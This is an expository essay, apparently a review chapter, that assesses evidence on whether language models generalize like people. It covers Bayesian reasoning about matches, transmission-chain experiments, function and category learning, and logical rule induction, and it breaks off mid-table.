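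People and models might also match on a small task because both prefer simple hypotheses. Of the possible causes of a match, this one would apply to the widest range of settings, because almost any situation allows both simpler and more complicated hypotheses.

Bayes' rule can combine the marginal argument and the common-cause argument in one calculation. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Let S be the claim that a model generalizes broadly as people do, including in the situations that matter for the decision at hand. Suppose we give S a probability of 30 per cent before the test, and that a broadly similar model would match people on the task with probability 0.9. If a dissimilar model would match with probability 0.6, then

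P(S | match) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

If a dissimilar model would match with probability only 0.1, the same match raises our belief from 30 per cent to 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the first case. The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if S is true divided by its probability if S is false. The ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 9 in the second.

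The marginal argument implies that a learner without broad similarity always has some chance of matching, since something like learner 2 is always possible. The common-cause argument implies that this chance may still be low. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment it was close to 1, because models with either rule could answer the ambiguous questions correctly. Success on those questions had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it could not show which rule a model had learned.

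An easy task can still be useful when a model fails it. In the case with 0.6, a mismatch lowers the probability of S from 30 to about 10 per cent. Five independent matches with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise it from 30 to about 76 per cent, but if the model passes all five tasks because the same textbook was in its training data, the five matches provide little more evidence than one.

Whether 79 per cent is enough depends on the use. A psychologist piloting an experiment can accept a one-in-five chance of being wrong, but a hospital probably can't.

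### What makes a match informative

A task is informative if a model dissimilar to humans would probably fail it. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths and colleagues ask for tasks that differ enough from the training data and for comparisons of errors as well as accuracy. Both requests follow from the likelihood ratio, because they reduce the chance that a dissimilar model would match humans.

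If a model's training text could have included the answers, the model may match people without generalizing as they do. The six category types are exposed to this problem because so much has been published about them. Using new pictures helps only a little, since a model may recognize the familiar structure behind them. Using a new structure is better, especially if the experimenters collect the human answers after the model's training has ended.

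The result should also be one that rival explanations don't predict. Almost any account of learning makes Type I the easiest, so a match there is weak evidence, but a match on Type II at least counts against generalization by overall similarity. In function learning, predicting 4 after 1, 2 and 3 is almost no evidence of a human-like bias. People who have learned a quadratic curve tend to make it too straight when they extend it, which a program that fits the right formula would not do. A model that errs in the same direction and by a similar amount therefore provides better evidence.

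Shared errors are generally stronger evidence of similar priors than shared correct answers, because solvers with different priors can both arrive at the truth. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and two unrelated solvers each have a 90 per cent chance of getting it right. Both will give the correct answer 81 per cent of the time. When both are wrong, and every wrong answer is equally likely, they will give the same answer in only one case in nine.

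In practice, some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Griffiths and colleagues note that world knowledge interferes with judgments of logical validity in both people and language models. A person might accept the invalid argument "All birds lay eggs; hens lay eggs; so hens are birds" because its conclusion is true. A model might accept it because it reasons as people do, or because its training favours sentences likely to appear in text. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs cases in which they predict different errors.

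A task can meet all these conditions and still include only grey bars. A match on that task would be good evidence of a common cause, but it would not establish how far that cause extends.

### Whether a shared preference for simplicity is enough

The most general answer comes from Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*. The theorem implies that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learner gets 50 per cent of unseen cases right. They argue that real problems are not a random sample of the possible ones, since real data are mostly simple, and that neural networks are biased towards simple data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces the data.

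The number sequences came from formulas that combined the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance, so part of the preference comes from the design of the network.

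This is good evidence that language models prefer some kind of simplicity, but the length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to state it. In ordinary words, learner 1's favourite hypothesis is "it rises", and learner 2's is "it rises for grey bars and falls for red ones". If we had a word "ralls", meaning "rises for grey bars and falls for red ones", and a word "fises" for the reverse, learner 2's hypothesis would be "it ralls", and learner 1's would be "it ralls for grey bars and fises for red ones". The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with invented colour words.

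The length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data differs between any two general programming languages by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant hardly matters for a large body of data. But the rules in a toy task are only a few symbols long, so the choice of language can easily change which of two rules is shorter.

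It is fair to object that nobody thinks in words like "ralls", and people and language models probably do share much of their vocabulary. But a model gets most of its vocabulary from text, so people and models will agree on which rules are simple only as far as they share concepts. For example, "move the first auxiliary" is the simpler rule if a sentence is a string of words, but "move the main auxiliary" is at least as simple if it is a tree of phrases. Zhao and colleagues found that some networks learned the first rule and others the second, even with the same design and the same data.

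*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) states that a bias towards simplicity improves generalization only if the data are simple in a similar sense, and will probably worsen it on more random data. In the hospital, a preference for short rules would favour "buy the cheapest" over "buy the cheapest that is safe for patients". A sensible employee chooses the longer rule because of what he knows about hospitals, and "buy what the hospital needs" may seem like the simplest description of the job to him. A model with the same preference for simplicity would choose the same rule only if it also interpreted the instruction in terms of the hospital's purpose.

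Simplicity may well explain why models and people both favour rising lines. But the more widespread this preference is, the weaker a match is as evidence that a model resembles people in particular. If untrained networks already show the preference to some degree, a model unlike people in most other respects could easily pass the same test, and the probability of a match without broad similarity would be nearer to 0.6 than to 0.1.

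## What transmission chains with language models have shown

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 three kinds of task that psychologists had run with chains of people: estimating everyday quantities, judging how strongly one thing causes another, and estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each experiment had 100 chains of 12 steps. They set the temperature to 1 so that GPT-4 would sample its answers, as the convergence theorem requires.

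### Lifespans, films and pharaohs

In the lifespan experiment, a chain runs as follows:

1. A program picks a starting age from a range that goes up to 150.
2. The program asks GPT-4 what age a random man of that age might reach, and GPT-4 answers with a single number, for instance 78.
3. The program draws a new age at random between 1 and 78, for instance 31, and asks the same question about a man of 31.
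4. After 12 rounds, the program records the last answer. The last answers of all 100 chains form the estimated prior.

GPT-4 supplies only the hypothesis (a lifespan) here, while the program supplies the data (an age) by a rule that the researchers chose. The chain recovers the prior only if GPT-4 treats the age as a product of that rule, and the wording of the prompt makes this doubtful. Suppose half of all men died at 40 and half at 80. The two groups would be equally common among men who are now 30, so a forecaster who takes the question literally would give each lifespan a probability of one half. Under the program's rule, though, a man who dies at 40 is twice as likely to be assigned the age of 30 as a man who dies at 80, so the forecaster should favour 40 by two to one. The literal forecaster's chain would show a lifespan of 40 in a third of cases instead of half. Real lifespans vary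 much less than this, so the error is probably no more than a few years.

The other five quantities were film earnings, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns, film running times and cake baking times. The researchers estimated that the chains took 2 steps to settle for lifespans but 11 for film earnings, which leaves little margin in a chain of 12.

Zhu and Griffiths had the human results only as figures in earlier papers, so they compared the distributions by eye. The peaks matched for all six quantities, but they did not quantify how closely the rest of each distribution agreed. A pooled histogram also cannot show whether any individual person holds the expectations it depicts.

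The distributions differed most for the pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were more accurate. This is the only one of the six quantities for which Zhu and Griffiths report a systematic human error. The mismatch therefore matters more than one in six would suggest, because shared errors are better evidence of similar priors than shared right answers.

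An older experiment with BERT, a language model whose training text is known, suggests where the agreement on the other quantities comes from. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) used a program that repeatedly hid one randomly chosen token in a sentence and had BERT fill the gap. It compared 5,000 sentences produced this way with sentences from Wikipedia and the collection of books on which BERT was trained. The rankings of words by frequency in the two sets had a correlation of 0.75, or 0.83 for words that occurred more than ten times. BERT's prior therefore largely reflected its training text, with slightly too many nouns and too few verbs. The chains also produced sentences that few people would write, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

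GPT-4 is a far larger model of a different kind, but its training text surely included many film running times and cake recipes. A chain may therefore recover little more than stored facts about such quantities.

### Causes and coins

The causal task leaves less room for stored facts, because it concerns an unnamed protein and an unnamed gene. GPT-4 reads how many of 16 DNA fragments had the gene switched on without the protein, and how many of another 16 had it switched on with the protein. It then estimates two strengths. The background strength w₀ is the share of fragments that switch on without the protein. The protein's strength w₁ is the share of switched-off fragments that the protein would switch on. The program draws the next counts from these estimates, using

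P(on | protein) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

With w₀ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.7, for example, the gene switches on in 79 per cent of the exposed fragments. In a second version, the protein can stop the gene from switching on, and the probability that the gene switches on becomes w₀(1 − w₁), or 9 per cent for the same strengths.

The resulting priors looked like the human ones, again by eye. They also looked alike under four other cover stories for the version in which the cause produces the effect, including one about psychics who try to make molecules emit light. The researchers then tested whether the prior from the chain could predict GPT-4's judgments. They asked GPT-4 for new judgments about samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments, combined each of three priors with the same data by Bayes' rule, and compared the resulting averages with GPT-4's answers. The three were the prior from the chain, a uniform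 prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, and a "sparse and strong" prior from earlier work on human causal learning, which expects few causes but powerful ones.

| Protein's effect | Measure | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Prior from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces | Correlation with GPT-4's answers | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Produces | Typical error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
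| Prevents | Correlation with GPT-4's answers | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Prevents | Typical error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The prior from the chain predicts GPT-4's judgments only slightly better than a uniform prior does. The clearest gain is in the correlation for preventive causes, but the typical error there is slightly larger than with the uniform prior. Any prior would have struggled to show a large advantage here, because 16 or 32 observations mostly determine the answer by themselves. For the same reason, the errors are surprisingly large, at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that error comes from the randomness of sampling at temperature 1, and the rest suggests that GPT-4's judgments depend on something that none of the three priors captures. Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they "successfully recovered" GPT-4's implicit prior, but the table supports a weaker claim, that the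 chain's distribution slightly improves predictions of new judgments on the same task.

For the coins, GPT-4 received the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. The program used the predicted proportion as the coin's new probability of heads. By the last step, this probability was close to 0 or 1 in most chains, as in human studies. According to *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, chains of people learning a language with unpredictable variation gradually eliminate the variation, although each person's bias against it is weak.

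But a learner with no prior expectations about coins could produce the same result. If the model just repeats the proportion it was shown, predicting 60 heads in a hundred after seeing 6 in ten, the probability changes at random from step to step until one step produces ten heads or ten tails. After that, it stays fixed. About 60 per cent of chains that start at one half would be stuck after 12 steps. GPT-4's chains may reflect a prior that coins are heavily biased, a tendency to copy proportions, or some of each, and we can't tell which from the histogram.

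### The date of superhuman AI

After finding agreement where human priors are known, Zhu and Griffiths ran chains on events for which human priors are unknown. For one of these events, they told GPT-4 that AI reaches human level by a certain year and asked when AI might surpass people in all areas. The program then drew a new year between 2024 and GPT-4's answer to use in the next prompt. The median final answer was 2042, compared with 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

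The researchers suggest that such distributions probably resemble expectations that people hold but have never put into words, and that a model could stand in for a survey. They offer this partly as a way to form a promising first hypothesis about human beliefs, which is reasonable. Using the distributions to measure those beliefs assumes that the model's agreement with people on cakes and films extends to these questions, and that assumption needs support. The agreement could come from facts in the training text, but no text contains the date of a Mars colony. The training text does contain other people's forecasts. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the paper cites for comparison, gave superhuman AI an even chance of arriving by 2047.

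The chain's arithmetic makes the dates even harder to interpret. Suppose GPT-4 had no prior over dates and always added nine or ten years to the year in the prompt. The program's random draw halves the distance from 2024 on average, and the model's answer would then add nine or ten years. These two effects would balance at a median between 2041 and 2043. Adding eleven and fourteen years would likewise produce the medians for carbon emissions and Mars. The reported medians do not rule this out, though there is no evidence that GPT-4 did it. Researchers could easily test for it by checking whether the gap between the year in the prompt and the year in the answer stays the same when the prompt year changes.

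All of this concerns a model from 2023. The chains described below mostly use later models, though for different tasks.

### Chains with invented words

*Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on naming colours. A chain starts with between 2 and 14 made-up words assigned at random to the colours on a 330-colour chart, which removes some of what a model could have memorized. The model sees a small sample of colours with their words and then names the whole chart. A sample of its answers goes into the next prompt.

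The researchers score each naming system by how efficiently it compresses colours into words. If M is the colour the speaker has in mind, W the word and U the colour the listener must work out, an efficient system makes

I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

as small as possible. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. The first term measures how complex the vocabulary is, the second how accurately it communicates, and β how much accuracy is worth. A language with a single colour word scores zero on both. Natural languages come close to the best accuracy possible for their complexity, and earlier chains of people moved towards that limit too.

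Both models' chains did the same, and they also grew more similar to the colour vocabularies of 110 languages of non-industrialized societies. But Llama's chains stayed with simpler systems than human languages use, while Gemini's covered the full range of complexity found in human languages. Gemini's systems became more efficient when the model received colours as numbers, but followed the course of the human chains more closely when it received them as images.

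Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models do not merely imitate their training data. The invented words rule out direct copying of a vocabulary but not reusing its boundaries, because a model that recognizes two sets of colour values as "red" can give both the same new word. In their separate test with English colour terms, Gemini scored 0.69 from images and 0.65 from numbers on a measure of agreement with English speakers, and Llama scored 0.55, so the models had English boundaries to reuse. Any learner that gives similar colours the same name will also improve on a random start. The naming systems' closeness to the theoretical limit is better evidence for their conclusion, since the systems also did better than hypothetical variants of themselves.

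Artificial languages are harder to solve from memory. *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) used text descriptions of 27 pictures that varied in shape, colour and number, with three options for each. Each picture had a random name such as "watopo". Two copies of Llama 3 70B learned 15 of the names from their prompts, then played a game in which one named a picture and the other had to pick it out from several. Afterwards each copy named all 27 pictures. The next pair learned part of the more structured of the two vocabularies, and six such chains ran for eight generations.

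As in human chains, the languages soon became easier to learn. In one early language, "pepi" came to mean two copies and "pitite" three. But the names also grew longer, whereas people tend to shorten them. More names also stood for several pictures. In that language, "ginupepi" meant two copies of the second shape, whether orange, blue or green. The share of distinct names fell from 71 per cent in the first generation to 52 per cent in the last. People's languages can also lose distinct names in this way, but the need to communicate usually prevents it.

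The procedure may be one cause. Llama always took the most probable token, so once it had used a name twice, that name became more likely the next time. Always taking the most probable token also means that the final languages are not samples from a prior. The researchers favored structure by choosing the more structured vocabulary at each generation, but their main measure of structure did not rise significantly over the eight generations.

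*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models directly. Fifteen pairs of people, fifteen pairs of Llama 3 70B models and fifteen pairs of one person and one model played the same game. Each pair played repeated rounds together, without passing its language to a new generation. At the end, 84 per cent of people's names were distinct, against 62 per cent of the models' names, which were also longer and had a more rigid order of parts. People improved from 52 to 80 per cent correct over four rounds, while the models coordinated in the first round and then stopped improving. The mixed pairs reached 66 per cent, and their languages looked more human than model-like, so the models apparently adapted to people more than the reverse.

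The models match people well where the training text could supply the answer, partially for colours, and worst for a language that nobody had ever written down. This ordering suggests that shared text caused much of the agreement, but doesn't establish it, because the experiments also differ in model, temperature and how the researchers measured agreement.

### Retelling stories and news

In retelling chains, each learner passes on a text, and the chain ends with the kind of text that survives repetition. It is less clear what hypothesis, if any, the learner holds. People's retellings favour negative over positive information, social over non-social information and details that fit stereotypes. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield reported that GPT-3.5 had similar biases. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* explains that they used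 the same stories as the human experiments, and attributes the similarity to models learning from text written by people. The training data could also have included the stories themselves, or papers about them.

This match depended on what the researchers counted. Acerbi and Stubbersfield coded particular pieces of information in each story and measured how many survived, so they could not detect invented material or changes in point of view. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted what the retellers made up, and people clearly invented more than ChatGPT. Some people also switched to another character's point of view, even late in a chain.

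Even a model that matched people on all of these biases would not be a good guide to what a person will pass on. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* covered every type of content bias with support in the literature, and the general effects in its statistical analysis explained only 11 per cent of the variation in what people recalled. Adding differences between individual cases raised this to 52 per cent.

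Human and model chains also differ greatly in length. *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes three steps as standard for people and needed 1,080 participants for its 360 chains. Models can go much further. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps on six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The models had to rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it, starting from 20 texts by people. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. For each property they fitted a line,

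final value = a + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at a / (1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. For instance, with a = 0.3 and s = 0.25, texts drift towards 0.4 with a strength of 0.75.

They found such a point for every model, task and property. The attractors for toxicity were the strongest and lay close to zero. An attractor's position often depended on the model. Its pull was strongest when the model could write freely, weaker when it took inspiration from a text and weakest when it rephrased one. This makes it harder to learn about open-ended behaviour from constrained tasks, because a model's own tendencies had the most influence when the instructions constrained it least. A single answer can also mislead. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than those of the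 smaller Llama 3 after one step, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic.

Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that models have priors as people do, and an attractor can be defined without that assumption. They do assume a single end point in their formula, which fits poorly where the texts of both Llama models split into two groups, one more positive than the other.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran the longest and most recent chains. In *Lost Before Translation*, they had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on the important parts of a text 100 times, with 100 chains for each text. They wrote one of the texts themselves, a 195-word news article about a library renovation, so the model cannot have memorized it. About 9 of the article's 26 facts and qualifications survived, and most of the losses came within the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations, percentages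 and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within a few steps.

People tend to make claims sound more certain when they retell them. Gemini's chains made hesitant texts more assertive and assertive texts less so. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain, started with scores from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4. A balanced text about data privacy lost an average of two of its three points of view.

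Ghafouri and Ferrara then had about 200 people read the original texts and about 200 others read the retold ones. Readers found the retold versions more credible and polished but less balanced, and they remembered fewer facts from them.

In posts about changing jobs, whether anxiety persisted depended heavily on the instruction. Another language model judged each post's dominant emotion. After 100 steps, 96 per cent of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious and 94 per cent of the angry ones were still angry, but only 4 per cent of the disgusted ones still expressed disgust. The researchers then asked Gemini to share the text with a human reader instead of another AI. In that single step, the share of anxious posts that remained anxious fell from 96 to 27 per cent, and most of the others became hopeful.

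## Function, category and rule learning compared in people and language models

A transmission chain shows where a model's answers end up after many steps. Researchers can also give a model one learning task at a time and record its errors as it sees more examples. This method requires no assumptions about convergence, and psychologists already have detailed data on how people perform on several such tasks, in some cases including the share of people who gave each answer to each item.

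### How a kernel describes expectations about curves

A Gaussian process makes the claim that people expect smooth curves precise enough to compare with a model's predictions. It is a prior over curves in which the height at each input has a bell-shaped distribution and the heights at any two inputs have a specified correlation. The formula for that correlation, called the kernel, determines how quickly a curve may change.

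Two kernels mark the extremes. If δ is the distance between two inputs, and the length scale is 1, they are

rough (Matérn ½): k(δ) = exp(−δ)

smooth (squared exponential): k(δ) = exp(−δ²/2)

When two inputs are 0.1 apart, the heights of a rough curve typically differ by 0.44 standard deviations, and those of a smooth curve by 0.10. When the inputs are 0.01 apart, the differences are 0.14 and 0.01. Moving the inputs ten times closer makes the difference ten times smaller on the smooth curve, which therefore has a definite slope at every point. On the rough curve, the difference shrinks only about threefold, so the curve stays jagged however far one zooms in, like a chart of share prices. A longer length scale stretches either kind of curve sideways, so heights stay correlated over greater distances.

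Once some points are known, Bayes' rule gives a new bell curve for the height at any other input. Its mean is the best guess, and its variance measures how uncertain that guess is. A rough kernel leaves more uncertainty between the known points, because a rough curve can change more over the same distance.

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave such curves to three Qwen-3 models, which have 8, 14 and 32 billion openly available weights. For each input dimension from one to four, the researchers drew 200 functions from each of four kernels: the rough and the smooth kernel, each with length scales of 1 and 8. Each prompt listed up to 49 noisy pairs of x and y, with x between 0 and 29, and the model had to predict y for a new x.

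They compared the models' errors with those of a Gaussian process fitted to the same data and with the error expected from copying the y of the nearest x. As examples accumulated, the Qwen models generally came close to the Gaussian process and stayed well below the copying error. The two larger Qwen models did better than the smallest but not noticeably better than each other. Other model families did worse. Only the largest Llama model occasionally beat copying, and the Mistral models performed very poorly.

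A model could beat the copying rule after learning little more than what size of number to give. In the paper's settings, the heights of each curve and the noise both had a variance of 0.001. Someone who knew the curve exactly would still miss by 0.025 on average because of the noise, while someone who always answered zero would miss by 0.036. Copying does no better than 0.036, even when the nearest x is very close, because the copied point has noise of its own. The models also improved faster on smoother functions, which is better evidence of real learning because always answering zero would produce the same error however smooth the function was.

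With short length scales and a few examples, the models had lower errors than the Gaussian process. On average, no learner can have lower errors than a Gaussian process with the right kernel and settings, so this one was probably not quite the best possible predictor.

### Do the models expect rough curves?

Akata and colleagues scored each model's answers under several kernels. For each prompt and kernel, they computed the bell curve that the kernel implies for the new y and recorded the logarithm of its height at the model's answer. The kernel with the highest average score should approximate the model's inductive bias. Psychologists use similar methods on people, as in *The Human Kernel* (Wilson et al., 2015).

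For one-dimensional functions, the rough kernel scored highest and the smooth one lowest at every model size, even when the functions were smooth. Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern. Earlier experiments by Schulz and colleagues suggest that people favour smooth, predictable functions, so Akata and colleagues conclude that the models diverge from human expectations.

Their control experiment casts doubt on this. They replaced the language model with ideal Gaussian-process learners and scored the learners' predictions in the same way. A smooth learner's predictions on smooth functions also scored much higher under the rough kernel. Because the test classifies a smooth learner as rough, it cannot show by itself that a language model expects rough curves.

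The problem comes from the formula for the score,

log p = −½ log(2πv) − r²/(2v)

where r is the distance between the answer and the kernel's best guess, and v is the kernel's variance. Suppose a smooth and a rough kernel have the same best guess, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. An answer that misses this guess by 0.3 scores −3.1 under the smooth kernel and −0.4 under the rough one. Any miss of more than about 0.18 favours the rough kernel, simply because it allows for larger misses. An imprecise learner will therefore look rough whatever it expects.

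Akata and colleagues corrected for this by adding the same extra variance to every kernel's predictions and estimating its size from all the answers together. After the correction, smoother kernels sometimes fitted the Qwen models' answers better, depending on the data. The researchers report that one finding still held, a preference for short length scales within the smooth family. The answers therefore seem to favour curves whose heights quickly become unrelated as the inputs move apart. This may be right, but a short length scale also widens a kernel's predictions, and the correction reduces the resulting advantage without removing it. The paper's table of length scales uses the uncorrected scores.

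The results for several dimensions are even harder to interpret. The best-fitting kernel was of intermediate smoothness for two dimensions and the smoothest one for three and four, and Akata and colleagues infer that the models' prior adapts to the number of dimensions. A simpler explanation is that 49 points cover a line fairly well but leave a four-dimensional space almost empty. The Gaussian process then learns very little from them, and its variance stays near the starting value of 1 that the researchers set. Prediction errors that are small relative to this variance hardly affect the score, so the kernel with the narrower distribution scores best.

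The published scores fit this explanation. In four dimensions, the smallest Qwen model averages about −0.88 per answer under the rough kernel, close to the −0.92 for an answer at the centre of a bell curve with variance 1. The totals are also the same to three digits for rough and smooth functions, so they probably reflect how empty the space is more than any prior in the model.

Akata and colleagues also tested no human participants, which weakens the contrast with people. People's answers are noisy too, and might well look rough under the uncorrected test. A fair comparison would give people and models the same functions and apply the same correction to both.

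An older result agrees better with human behaviour. In 2023, Coda-Forno and colleagues reported that GPT-3 favoured rising functions, as people do, and that examples in the prompt could shift this preference. But a model can share people's expectation that a curve will rise without sharing their expectations about how smooth it will be, and comparing direction alone would miss that difference.

### What training on smooth curves changed

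Akata and colleagues then trained two of the Qwen models on one-dimensional functions from the smooth kernel with a length scale of 8, under which the models' answers had scored worst. They adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to produce the correct y as text. In reinforcement learning, the model generated several answers and received a higher reward for answers closer to the correct y.

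Both methods reduced errors on new functions, bringing them closer to those of the Gaussian process. The table gives average scores for the 8-billion-parameter model after 2,000 training steps, under the smooth kernel. Scores closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Functions in the test | Length scale used for scoring | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
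| Smooth | 1 | −195 | −28 | −64 |
| Smooth | 8 | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Rough | 1 | −425 | −393 | −247 |
| Rough | 8 | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Akata and colleagues conclude that both methods moved the models' inductive bias towards the training data, and that reinforcement learning generalized better. The table supports the conclusion about generalization for this model. Reinforcement learning also improved the fit on rough functions, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse at the longer length scale.

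The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of training can make a model more accurate on new curves, but weaker evidence that training shifts which curves the model expects. After training on functions with a length scale of 8, the model's answers still fit a length scale of 1 far better. If training mainly made the answers less erratic, every score would rise, with the largest gains under the kernels that penalize errors most. The researchers suggest that reduced noise is the likely reason a Llama model's scores rose under every kernel. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered the score on smooth functions under the training kernel, from −3,500 to −3,690.

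### Learners trained on tasks that a language model wrote

People might expect rising lines because most relationships they meet in daily life are like that. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea indirectly in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*. They asked Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, to invent about 10,000 pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and to write twenty plausible pairs of values for each. About 75 per cent of the resulting functions were linear, 12 per cent exponential, 7 per cent quadratic and 6 per cent periodic. The lines mostly rose and passed close to zero.

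The researchers then trained a small network from scratch on these tasks, without using any human answers. It had to predict each y from the preceding pairs, over thousands of different functions, until it could learn a new function in context.

The network's errors resembled people's. It learned rising lines better than falling ones, with mean squared errors of 0.53 and 0.93, and learned cyclic functions less well than others. It also underestimated values when extending a line beyond the examples. Jagadish and colleagues then compared the network's predictions with curves that people had drawn through 24 scatter plots. Where the curves extended beyond the points, the network's squared error relative to the drawings was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a network trained on functions from the hand-made prior of Lucas and colleagues, which favours lines.

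This supports the suggestion that a shared world could give people and machines similar expectations. It is not conclusive, because Claude 2 learned about the world from human writing, and people may write more about relations that already match their expectations. However, the researchers found similar proportions in the invented functions and in real data sets, which reduces this concern.

Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues had first tried the method on categories. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), they had Claude 2 write tasks such as sorting foods into healthy and unhealthy by their sodium, fat and protein. A network trained on these tasks then learned the six classic category types. The mean squared difference between its error rates and people's was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for a network trained on artificial categories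 with straight boundaries. The researchers set the randomness of each network's answers to fit the human data as closely as possible, which partly explains the match.

The network's advantage nearly disappears when the models are compared on individual choices. In a replication of the experiment with Types I to IV, Jagadish and colleagues estimate that the network best explains 43 per cent of participants and a clustering model from 1991 best explains 41 per cent, each with a margin of 5 points. The network also learns much faster than people. In an experiment on new objects, it reached its final pattern of answers after two blocks of trials, while people needed sixteen or more. A similar pattern of errors therefore does not imply a similar speed of learning, and speed may be what matters if a system acts after seeing only a few cases.

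When given the category task directly, Claude 2 stopped making errors on most types after three blocks. But Type II was harder for it than Types III, IV and V, the reverse of the usual human order. Claude 2 learned less like people than the small network, which was trained only on tasks Claude 2 had written. Claude 2's squared distance from the human error rates was 0.18, compared with 0.05 for the network on the same data.

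This weakens the argument that a language model must generalize as people do because it learned from text they wrote. Claude 2 had learned enough about ordinary categories to reproduce their statistics when asked, but it did not use that knowledge when it sorted abstract shapes. Newer models may do better. The human order also depends on the procedure.

### Logical rules

Jacob Feldman proposed in 2000 that a category is hard for people to learn if its shortest logical description is long. Psychologists call this length Boolean complexity, after the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and measure it by counting how many times the description mentions a feature. Type I takes one mention ("square"), Type II takes four ("black and square, or white and triangle"), and Type VI takes ten.

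Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested whether a concept's Boolean complexity also predicts how hard it is for language models to learn. Each prompt introduced an invented word, "bnik", and gave twenty examples stating how many apples there were, how many Alice had, and whether she had "bnik" of the apples. Given new numbers of apples, the model had to judge whether she had "bnik" of them. Complexity was the number of logical or arithmetical operations in the word's meaning, so "less than 5" counted as one and "more than 5 and less than 10" as three.

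Average accuracy fell from 83 to 66 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and from 90 to 74 per cent in Qwen2 72B as the number of operations rose from one to five. Two other models showed the same trend. The correlations between complexity and accuracy are between −0.85 and −0.96, but each is based on only five averages, and the one for Qwen2 72B falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

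Wang and colleagues infer that the models share people's bias towards simple concepts. They may be right, but a learner without that bias could show the same decline in accuracy on longer rules. For instance, a program that copies the label of the most similar example will make most of its errors near the boundaries between "yes" and "no". "Less than 5" has one such boundary and "more than 5 and less than 10" has two, so the program will do worse on the longer rule. To show a preference for simplicity, the researchers would need to give the models examples that fit both a short and a long rule, then test them on a case where the two rules give different answers. They would also need human participants, and this experiment had none.

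A 2016 experiment by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues provided a richer human data set. Participants saw sets of one to five coloured shapes, decided which shapes were "wudsy" or fitted some other made-up word, and then saw the right answers. Of the 112 rules, 34 combine features of a single object, as in "blue or small", and the other 78 depend on the rest of the set, as in "same colour as another object".

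The best existing explanation of the human answers was a Bayesian language-of-thought model. It starts with a few logical concepts, builds candidate rules from them and weighs these by Bayes' rule. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, asked whether language models, which have no built-in logical concepts, could explain the answers equally well.

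They replaced each picture with a phrase such as "medium blue rectangle". This makes the task possible for a text model, but it also selects the relevant features for the model. The phrase lists only size, colour and shape, which are exactly the features that the rules use, whereas a person looking at a shape could in principle wonder whether its position matters.

The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when learners had seen the most evidence. For GPT-4 and the Bayesian model, it also gives the share of rules they had formulated correctly by the end.

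| Learner | Accuracy, rules about one object | Accuracy, rules about the set | Correct final rule, one object | Correct final rule, the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% | unknown | unknown |
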